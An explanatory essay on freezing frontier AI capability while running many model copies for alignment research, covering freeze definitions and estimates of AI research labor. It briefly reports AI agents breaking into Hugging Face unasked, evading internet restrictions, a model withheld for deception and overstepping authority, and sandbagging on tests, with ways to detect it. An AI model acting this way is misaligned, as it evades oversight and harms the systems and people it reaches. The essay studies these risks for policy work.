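# Scaling AI research labor while freezing frontier model capability

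## What does it mean to add AI research labor without making AI more capable?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems can now do some of it. This has led to a proposal that developers begin a capability freeze, meaning they stop making their most capable models any more capable, and use the models they already have for alignment research. The amount of AI labor could still grow during a freeze, because developers could run more copies of a model, run each copy faster and let it work for longer.

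Whether this is a good plan depends on how much research the extra labor would yield and whether the frozen systems' capabilities would stay fixed. Even without training a new model, better tools and instructions can help an old one achieve more, and so can some of the techniques that alignment researchers develop. Capability creep is the term for gains like these, which the freeze does not cover.

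### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. Developers set the weights by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behavior they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

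Running the finished model is called inference, and the computing power it uses is inference compute. Inference does not change the weights. Each running instance of the model is a copy, and thousands of copies can run at once from the same weights. A copy produces tokens one at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Each copy therefore has a serial speed, the rate at which it works through steps that each need the previous step's result, and running more copies does not increase it.

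By itself, a model only produces text. To do research, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run code, search files, keep notes and give parts of a task to other copies of itself. The model and scaffold together make up an AI research agent.

The proposal relies on being able to train a model once and then run many copies of it. Training takes months and a vast amount of computing, but the resulting file supports as many copies as there are chips to run them, whereas more than twenty years of education produces one human researcher. The developer already owns or rents many chips because it needed them for training.

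A standard rule of thumb gives a sense of the size of this. Take a model with *N* weights. Processing one token takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training on one token takes about 6*N*, because the algorithm must also work backward through the model to find out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. If the run lasts for a time *T*, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* operations a second, and when the same chips run the finished model they can process this many tokens a second:

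$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

In the time it took to train a model, the same chips could run it on three times as many tokens as the training used, regardless of the model's size. If a hypothetical training run used 30 trillion tokens and lasted 100 days, the chips could then process about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 200,000 copies at once, each working at 50 tokens a second. Larger training runs also allow more copies, because developers who spend more compute generally train on more data.

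The practical number would probably be lower. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and long documents require extra computing that the rule ignores. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the computing already goes into running the model. Customers already use a large part of a developer's chips for inference, so a freeze would free up only the chips that had been training and testing new models. Even a much lower number would still be very large compared with the number of people who work on alignment.

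### The argument for stopping at a useful model

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI that a developer, or the world as a whole, has built. The safety range is the range of capability within which that developer can build and use AI without losing control of it. A developer risks losing control when the frontier moves beyond this range. Safety progress widens the range, capability restraint limits how far the frontier advances, and good risk evaluation helps developers judge whether the frontier is still within the range.

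Both notions simplify a lot. Capability is not a single quantity, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging which experiments are worth running. The safety range also varies, since it is wider for a company that does everything right than for the same company with tired staff and a launch date to meet.

In these terms, the case for a freeze goes like this:

1. There is a band of capability in which models can speed up alignment research a great deal but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions around them.
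2. Developers stop advancing the frontier once it is inside that band.
3. They spend the compute that would have gone into the next models on running copies of the present ones.
4. The research that the copies do widens the safety range until it takes in the next, more capable generation.

This band of capability is usually called the sweet spot, and much depends on whether it exists. The hopeful view is that models weaker than people in most respects are easier to align than models that surpass them, and that enough weak models could still do a huge amount of work. The models would not need perfect values, but their overseers would need to recognize both progress on pieces of the alignment problem and dangerous actions, such as an attempt to break into the servers. However, the dangerous abilities could arrive before the helpful ones. The band could also be so narrow that developers cross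 it in a few months, or developers could fail to get models to apply their skills to alignment even when the models have the necessary ones.

The evidence on where today's models stand is mixed. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, with no human input between attempts. This is real research, but an automated evaluator could score every attempt, and much of alignment has no such evaluator.

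In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If this rough forecast is anywhere near right, models are close to the upper edge of the sweet spot.

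A developer could put copies to work on alignment without freezing capability. But models become useful for alignment research at about the same time as they become useful for research on making AI more capable. Better models then help build still better ones, which speeds up the frontier along with the safety work. Amodei writes that this process, recursive self-improvement, is starting to happen across the industry. A freeze would stop this, but alignment research would lose the benefit of ever better AI researchers. Apart from any capability creep, the copies would be no more able on the last day of a freeze than on the first, so the gains would have to come from their number, speed and hours, and from what they had already found out.

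The same reasoning affects when to stop, because a pause before models can do alignment research gives extra time only to human researchers. Amodei has a somewhat different reason for thinking that a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks present models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His case treats the models mainly as objects of study, while the case for a freeze with scaled-up labor depends on the stronger claim that they are also competent researchers.

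Some people who want restraint would use the time differently. Carlsmith explains that someone who is pessimistic enough about alignment research on anything like current AI, or afraid enough that it will lead to capability breakthroughs, can argue for using the time to enhance human abilities instead. Carlsmith disagrees, partly because he doubts that a halt could last for decades. If the time is short, he wants to use it for research on actual AI systems, including automated research.

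### Counting the labor

How much labor would a freeze supply? The starting point is a product of four factors:

$$\text{gross labor} = \text{copies} \times \text{speed} \times \text{hours} \times \text{quality}$$

*Copies* is the number of instances working on alignment at the same time. *Speed* is how fast one copy completes a piece of work relative to a person. *Hours* is how long a copy works relative to a person, which can reach 3 because chips can run around the clock while a person works an eight-hour day. *Quality* is the research value of a unit of the copy's work relative to a unit of a human researcher's. The result is in researcher-equivalents, where one researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that yields as much research progress as one human researcher in the same time.

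In a made-up example, 2,000 AI copies each work five times as fast as a person, for three times as many hours, at a tenth of the quality. Together they equal 2,000 × 5 × 3 × 0.1 = 3,000 researcher-equivalents.

A freeze is meant to hold quality fixed while the other three factors can change. Those three are not fully independent, because a given set of chips can usually run many copies slowly or fewer copies fast. Quality is the least trustworthy factor because a single number averages over very different abilities. A copy may be worth several people at writing code and almost nothing at choosing what to investigate. If the project cannot do without work that AI does badly, the average overstates the total labor.

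Several factors reduce the gain from running more copies. Copies that run from the same weights tend to have the same ideas, so a thousand of them may pursue far fewer than a thousand separate lines of work. Some research has to be done in sequence because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one is finished, and extra copies don't shorten that sequence. Alignment researchers also need computing power to train and test models, and this experiment compute comes from the same stock of chips that runs the copies. Finally, somebody has to review the results. If only people can be trusted to do that, the number and speed of reviewers limit overall progress, however many papers the copies write.

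These four losses can grow as copies are added, rather than staying at fixed percentages. Review and experiment compute can limit progress, so beyond some point another thousand copies add nothing. It therefore helps to distinguish the labor multiplier, the factor by which AI increases research labor, from the output multiplier, the factor by which research progress increases. If 3,000 researcher-equivalents joined a field of 1,000 people, the gross labor multiplier would be 4, but the output multiplier could easily be less than 2.

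### From a 2023 post to the calls of 2026

In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a version of the idea in which a cautious coalition of developers has a lead of some months over everyone else. The coalition advances AI capabilities as fast as its rivals until further progress would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover, then stops and turns all its effort to alignment. Finnveden estimated that each month of lead was worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, using a conversion rate between tokens and human work that he admitted he had more or less made up. He did not find the prospect comforting, and thought a collective slowdown would be much safer than one group rushing to meet a short deadline.

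Carlsmith placed the idea in a broader theory in an essay series he began in 2025. The tenth essay describes Finnveden's kind of case as "burning a lead," in which a developer that is ahead slows down unilaterally and uses its lead to work on safety. Because a lead won by racing may not provide much time, he focuses mostly on joint restraint by many actors. He also warns against picturing one long pause that solves the problem. He prefers a regime in which developers can slow down or stop at every new level of capability, and proceed when they meet the safety standard for the next one.

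In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request is milder than a freeze. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

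In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his call the day it came out, but Berkowitz noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

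No developer has adopted the full freeze that Finnveden imagined, but OpenAI has come close to parts of one. In August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that pause covered inference as well as training, so it cut off AI labor along with capability growth. OpenAI then dropped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was deceptive and tended to exceed its authority in internal tests. The company hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which a capability freeze would presumably rule out.

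Anthropic's step in November looks more like the proposal in one respect, because it moved labor toward safety. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of capabilities engineers moved to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. But these are human researchers, and smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay.

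## What exactly would be frozen?

The pauses of 2026 stopped different things, including some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning and a single pretraining run at Anthropic. No developer can freeze capability directly, so a rule has to fix something observable, such as a file, an amount of computing or a test score, in the hope that capability will stay fixed too.

Four changes to an existing model show how much the possible rules differ. A developer could:

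- let the same weights write ten times as many thinking tokens, the working notes that a model produces before it answers
- put the same weights in a better scaffold
- distill the model, meaning train a smaller one to reproduce its behavior, and get equal scores at a tenth of the cost
- fine-tune the same weights on alignment research

Any of these could increase the supply of alignment labor or improve it. Whether they break a freeze depends on what the freeze fixes.

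### The weights

A freeze on weights would bar developers from using any model that did not exist when the freeze began. Inspectors could check this by computing a digital fingerprint of each model's weight file and comparing it with the one they recorded at the start. Developers could still let a model think longer or give it a better scaffold, since neither changes the weights, but using a newly distilled or fine-tuned model would break the rule.

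The ban on distillation greatly limits the amount of research labor available. In the made-up example of 2,000 copies that equal 3,000 researchers, a distilled model that needed a tenth of the compute would let the same chips run 20,000 copies, equal to 30,000 researchers before any losses from crowding. The ban gives up nine-tenths of that possible labor to prevent the use of a model that, judged by test scores, is no more capable than the original.

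Alignment researchers also need to train models. They alter a model to see whether it becomes more honest, or deliberately train a flawed one to see whether their tests catch the flaw. A freeze on weights would stop these experiments and preserve whatever faults the deployed model had when the freeze began. An exemption for experimental models would allow the experiments, but inspectors would then have to find out what each new set of weights was for, and the rule would no longer be easy to check.

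### Training compute

A cap on the size of training runs is less restrictive. Distillation and fine-tuning usually take much less compute than the original run, so a cap just below the scale of a frontier run would permit both.

However, the same compute produces better models as training methods improve, so capability could keep rising under the cap. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organization that tests AI models. Speaking in a personal capacity, the employee thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it.

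In August 2026, the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes a much stricter rule. The government would require companies to use 100% of their compute to run inference for outside customers. This would leave none for training, and chips that customers did not need would have to sit idle. The group sees the pause as a stopgap, attractive because a government could impose it with little preparation.

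The group names two loopholes. Companies could generate large amounts of training data early and store it, so that capability would jump when training resumed. Their human engineers could also keep making existing models more efficient. For anyone who wants more alignment labor, the efficiency gains are hardly a loophole, since they allow more copies to run on the same chips. The stored data is more worrying because it does nothing for alignment during the freeze and shortens the delay that the freeze provides.

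Customers could also generate training data and sell it back to the developer. To prevent this, AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

As proposed, this pause is a good way to stop frontier progress but a poor way to scale up alignment labor. Internal inference would be illegal too, so the developer's own alignment team would lose all its AI copies. Outside researchers could still buy access, but they generally can't inspect or modify a commercial model's weights. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research during the pause, but warns that this would complicate the rule because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart.

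### A score on a capability index

A freeze could instead limit the results a model achieves. The obvious measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organization Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule, into a single number for each model.

Simply averaging the scores wouldn't work, because no model has taken every test and old tests become too easy. The index uses a method that educational testers developed for comparing students who sat different exams. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B connect the two, and with enough overlaps every model and every test fits on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

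$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. Epoch's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

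Epoch AI's measurement is serious work, but a freeze needs more precision than it provides. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with a 90% interval from 153.0 to 157.2. The frontier rises by the width of that interval in about three and a half months, so a model could improve quite a lot before anyone could be sure it had broken the limit. Values also shift slightly when Epoch adds new models and tests, so a rule would need to specify which edition counts.

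A large change in one skill can also have little effect on the index. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, because it aims to measure broad ability, and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Suppose a model has scores on all 41 benchmarks, equally weighted, and fine-tuning improves one of those scores by as much as a 20-point rise in capability would. The index would rise by only about 20/41, or half a point, well within the margin of error.

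The problem is worse if the index leaves out the dangerous skill entirely. Epoch AI excludes many cybersecurity benchmarks from its general index and includes them in a separate Cyber ECI. When Epoch gathered about fifteen such benchmarks to examine Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. A freeze based on the general index could miss a jump like that.

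A freeze would also make developers want low test scores. Today they want high ones, and Epoch worries that they choose flattering results or train their models for particular benchmarks. AI Futures Project expects that under a freeze, a company might make its model deliberately underperform on tests of AI research skill, a practice known as sandbagging.

The group thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks, since a model hiding a skill should need much less training to perform well than a model that never had it. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to sandbag. Both checks require access to internal models, and some tests would need to stay private so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

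A freeze would also have to specify how much the model may think. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes a model's highest score across thinking-effort settings, so the score already reflects extra thinking up to the highest setting tested. Ten times more thinking than that might raise the score.

METR (2026) treats a score as a function of how much the tester spends. Testers commonly raise the budget until the score levels off, then report that value. If the score never levels off, the model has no single capability to freeze, so the rule would have to name a budget. METR also describes the reverse measure, which is the lowest spending that reaches a fixed score. The distilled model would be unchanged on the first measure and ten times better on the second, so only a freeze on costs would prohibit it.

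### How well a model predicts text

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. For a text of *n* tokens, its logarithm is the average

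$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability reaches about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

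He does not name 0.70 or any other value as the limit. Developers would stop at an agreed level until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

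Perplexity is attractive because it measures progress in pretraining with a single number, and pretraining is, according to Pachocki, where surprising new abilities mainly come from. Developers have tracked perplexity since the early GPT models, while benchmarks become less useful over time. But OpenAI concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. In particular, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

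History suggests this gap is very large. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Epoch's index rose by more than 25 points in that time. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still built most of the reasoning models that followed.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Nobody knows how predictable the text ultimately is, so the lowest score a model could reach is also unknown. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach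 that minimum, so a limit set near it would have to be very precise.

A freeze defined by perplexity permits all four of the test changes. It sacrifices almost no alignment labor because it restricts almost nothing that a developer does with a model after pretraining.

### Dangerous skills and assessed risk

If the fear is of particular abilities, a freeze could cover only those and let everything else improve. Companies already publish thresholds for skills such as hacking that are supposed to trigger extra precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differ so much between companies that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. A post titled *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticizes OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement as too permissive and impossible to measure.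 It proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. A two-month horizon means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold is at least numerical, although testers would need a supply of tasks that take people months.

A freeze on dangerous skills is in principle good for alignment labor, because models could keep improving at useful research. But the ability to do AI research is itself one of the dangerous skills. Alignment researchers and people trying to make the next model more capable both design experiments, write training code and work out why a model behaved as it did. A strict limit on AI research skill would therefore also limit the skill that alignment needs most.

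Skills matter because of the harm they could lead to, and AI Futures Project would ideally limit that directly. Third-party assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. The group's example is a limit of roughly 1% a month for each company. That sounds low, but three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half would together run a risk of about 42%:

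$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 0.42$$

The group's own example works toward a total of around 40%, compared with 75% if development went at full speed.

Unlike the other definitions, a risk limit could account for the number of copies. A hundred thousand copies of a model can do things that ten cannot, as the attack on Hugging Face showed on a smaller scale, but both groups have the same weights, perplexity and benchmark scores. Assessors could decide that a larger workforce needed better monitoring or had to be cut. They could also favor safer designs that use ten times as much compute, so the same chips would supply a tenth of the labor.

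The weakness is that the freeze would depend entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and nobody could prove an estimate wrong until it was too late. A developer planning a year of alignment research would also struggle to know in advance what it could use.

### The models that may do AI research

AI Futures Project also considers a rule that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research, without capping frontier capability. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point at which models could sabotage research or align the next generation to themselves instead of to people. The rule has more effect when progress is fast, because the permitted models are then further behind the frontier. Amodei also lists speed limits on self-improvement and pacing the frontier as separate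 principles for legislation.

Epoch's scores give an idea of how far the permitted workforce would lag behind the newest model. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 158.6. The best model that had been out for at least nine months by then was o3, at 147.1. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the permitted workforce could manage tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model could.

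The loss would also affect alignment unless the rule exempted safety research. The group would ideally like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The rule would be much less burdensome if combined with a capability freeze. Nine months into the freeze, every model that existed at its start would qualify. New versions would still have to wait, because distillation and fine-tuning are both training. Read literally, the rule would bar a distilled copy of a two-year-old model from AI research for nine months, even if the copy could do nothing new. The group's alternative, a fixed capability ceiling, avoids this problem because it depends on a model's score instead of its age. However, the group thinks a single country could adopt only a fairly high ceiling.

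### The four changes under each definition

| What the rule fixes | Ten times the thinking tokens | Better scaffold | Distilled model at a tenth of the cost | Fine-tuning on alignment research | Cost in alignment labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Up to nine-tenths of possible copies; no specialist training |
| Size of training runs | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted below the cap | Permitted below the cap | Small |
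| All compute on outside customers | For customers only | For customers only | Forbidden | Forbidden | All AI labor inside the developer |
| Score on a general index | Permitted if the score does not rise | Permitted unless testers use it and the score rises | Permitted | Usually permitted, as a narrow gain barely registers | Small |
| Perplexity | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Almost none |
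| Dangerous skills | Permitted if tests stay below the limit | Permitted if tests stay below the limit | Permitted if it matches on those tests too | Doubtful, because the skills overlap | Better research skills |
| Assessed risk | Assessors decide | Assessors decide | Assessors decide, and may count the extra copies | Assessors decide | Unpredictable; possibly fewer copies |
| Nine-month minimum age for AI research | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden for nine months | Forbidden for nine months | About 10 index points while the frontier moves; much less in a freeze |

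The rules that are easiest to check don't limit extra thinking or better scaffolds. Inspectors can compare files, training runs and dates without finding out what the system can do with good tools and plenty of time. Extra thinking is still limited by compute, because a copy that writes ten times as many tokens on each task uses about ten times the compute, so the same chips can handle only a tenth as many tasks. Compute may not limit better scaffolds in the same way, since they may need almost no extra compute to run.

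For scaling up alignment labor, the best definition of a freeze probably combines a cap on training runs with tests of general ability and the main dangerous skills. The cap would block a new frontier model and be relatively easy to audit. The tests would catch some of what the cap misses, provided that testers use the developer's best scaffold and as large a thinking budget as the developer does. A developer could still distill its models, run many more copies, and fine-tune them for alignment research until they approached the limit on AI research skill. Regulators would have to decide where to set that limit.

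## How many human researchers would a frozen model be worth?

Wherever regulators set that limit, the labor available below it depends on how much text a developer's chips can produce and how much text an AI must write to do a researcher's work. The first is fairly easy to estimate, but plausible values for the second differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Finnveden's calculation

Finnveden's 2023 estimate is a good place to start because he shows his steps. He imagines a developer that spends a year training a model on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. Those chips could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he assumes that the developer gets half of that in practice. The calculation then goes like this:

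1. The developer follows the Chinchilla rule, a guideline that calls for about 20 tokens of training data per weight. A year of computing then produces a model with about 11 trillion weights.
2. At two operations per weight for each token, the same chips can run the finished model at about 23 million tokens a second.
3. One copy writes about 50 tokens a second, so 460,000 copies can run at once.
4. The model needs 100 tokens to make as much alignment progress as a human researcher makes in one second. Ten copies share the work and write 10 tokens each.
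5. A copy writes 10 tokens in a fifth of a second, so a team of ten works five times as fast as a person. The team also works 24 hours a day instead of eight.

Each team therefore gets through 15 months of research in a calendar month:

$$\frac{50 \text{ tokens a second}}{10 \text{ tokens per researcher-second}} \times \frac{24 \text{ hours}}{8 \text{ hours}} = 15$$

Dividing 460,000 copies into teams of ten gives 46,000 teams. Finnveden gets only 15,000, apparently because of an error in a footnote. He converts 23 million tokens per second into 230,000 researcher-seconds per second, then divides by 15. But only the 15 accounts for the longer working day. A person who works eight hours a day supplies, on average, a third of a second of research per second, so the model's output equals that of 690,000 people, and dividing that by 15 also gives 46,000 teams.

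So on his own assumptions, the model is worth 690,000 researcher-equivalents, three times as many as he reported. A bigger training run would raise the total. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute uses about 32 times the data. If the developer also finishes in four months instead of twelve, it needs three times as many chips for the same amount of training. Together, these changes would let it run about 100 times as many copies afterwards. At the same ratio of tokens to researchers, the 10 million tokens a second in the earlier 100-day example would be worth 300,000 researcher-equivalents.

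### How much depends on the exchange rate

Finnveden's made-up conversion rate is the 100 tokens in step 4. If the chips write *R* tokens a second and a researcher-second takes *k* tokens, then

$$\text{researcher-equivalents} = \frac{3R}{k}$$

where the 3 is for the longer working day. The answer is inversely proportional to a guess. Changing *k* can also change either the number of AI researchers or their speed, depending on whether the copies can divide up the extra text.

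| Tokens per researcher-second | Researcher-equivalents | With teams of ten copies | With 10 tokens per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 million | 46,000 teams at 150 times human pace | 460,000 single copies at 15 times |
| 100 | 690,000 | 46,000 teams at 15 times | 46,000 teams of ten at 15 times |
| 1,000 | 69,000 | 46,000 teams at 1.5 times | 4,600 teams of a hundred at 15 times |

A poor exchange rate produces slow researchers if the extra thinking has to happen in one long chain, but fewer, still very fast researchers if a hundred copies can think in parallel. The total labor is the same in both cases, but on any problem with many dependent steps, fast researchers would get much more done during a six-month freeze.

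It's hard to tell from first principles which row is right. At 100 tokens a second, an eight-hour day comes to 2.9 million tokens, or roughly two million words. No human researcher writes, or even thinks, nearly that many words in a day, so 10 tokens a second might be enough to match one if the model wastes little. But AI agents often write long plans, pursue dead ends and check the same thing repeatedly.

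Finnveden also meant tokens that do the work *safely*. A developer can use only the labor it has good reason to trust, so some useful work will go unused even if nothing is wrong with it. The methods that make a model trustworthy may also make it weaker, or require people to check more of its output. But if human researchers enter the freeze with a stock of well-defined problems, the copies can get more done with the same number of tokens.

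### Why one rate cannot cover all research

The number of human researchers a model is worth also varies between tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must speed up code that trains a small AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But Anthropic still finds large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals.

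The variation is large even within ordinary technical work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. An agent that fails at 75% of one kind of task and 21% of another can't have the same exchange rate for both, although success rates don't measure the exchange rate itself.

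For a whole project, what matters is an average over tasks. If task *i* takes up a share *sᵢ* of a human researcher's time, and the model needs *kᵢ* tokens to replace a second of that work, then

$$k = \sum_i s_i k_i$$

Suppose a model needs 10 tokens per researcher-second for nine-tenths of a project and 2,000 for the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 209 tokens per researcher-second, and the difficult tenth uses about 96% of the tokens. Using fewer tokens on the easy parts could therefore reduce the total by at most about 4%.

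Now suppose the model can't do the last tenth of the work at all, so people must do it. If a field of 1,000 researchers handed over everything else, it could complete at most ten times as many projects as before. The AI would be worth at most 9,000 extra researchers, whether the developer ran a hundred thousand copies or ten million.

Finnveden suspected that this kind of model, in which AI takes over one task at a time and then does it almost for free, was better than his token calculation. It suggests a very different answer from 690,000. Researchers can loosen the cap somewhat by choosing projects that need less of what AI does badly. For example, they might run a thousand crude experiments instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction might be only a single-digit percentage of research work. If it is 5%, people could complete up to 20 times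 as many projects. But it is much less clear whether that percentage applies to alignment, where researchers still disagree about what the right problems are.

### A million of the best researchers

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, instead starts with AI that is already good enough to replace the researchers, then guesses how many copies a company could run. For AI that fully automates AI research, he guesses it could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed. Together they would supply the labor of a million researchers.

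He builds up the 50 from four factors:

- 3 for working all hours without getting tired
- 5 for direct speed
- 2 for better coordination
- 2 for spending more or less computing as a step requires, or handing some of the work to a cheaper and faster model

These factors multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50 because it is a neater number and he worries that he is overestimating. His factors for hours (3) and direct speed (5) are the same as Finnveden's. He gets a higher overall speed because he adds factors for coordination and variable computing, both of which depend heavily on the scaffold.

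His million is quite close to the corrected 690,000, but the agreement doesn't mean much, because Finnveden picks an exchange rate and leaves the model's ability vague. Greenblatt specifies that each copy is about as good as the 10th-best human AI researcher, and perhaps the 100th-best person in similar professions once it has had time to adapt. He also sets a strict test for full automation, which is that progress would slow by less than 5% if a company removed all but five or ten of the people working on AI research.

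A capability freeze would probably have to start before that point, since it is partly meant to prevent models that can run AI research by themselves. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives some idea of the loss. He measures progress in effective compute, meaning the increase in computing that would improve a model as much as better methods do. For every tenfold gain, he guesses that a developer could run three times as many copies, make them 1.25 times as fast and improve their rank among human professionals by a factor of 20.

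Running this rule backward from full automation gives the following:

| Effective compute at the freeze | Copies | Speed | Researcher-equivalents | Rank of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 20,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 10th |
| One-tenth | 6,700 | 40 | 270,000 | 200th |
| One-hundredth | 2,200 | 32 | 71,000 | 4,000th |

Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, and at that pace each row is around ten months earlier than the one above. The drop in rank may matter more than the drop in numbers. He thinks the best research scientist at an AI company is much better than the median one, so 270,000 researchers equal to the 200th-ranked one would do less than 27% as much as a million equal to the 10th.

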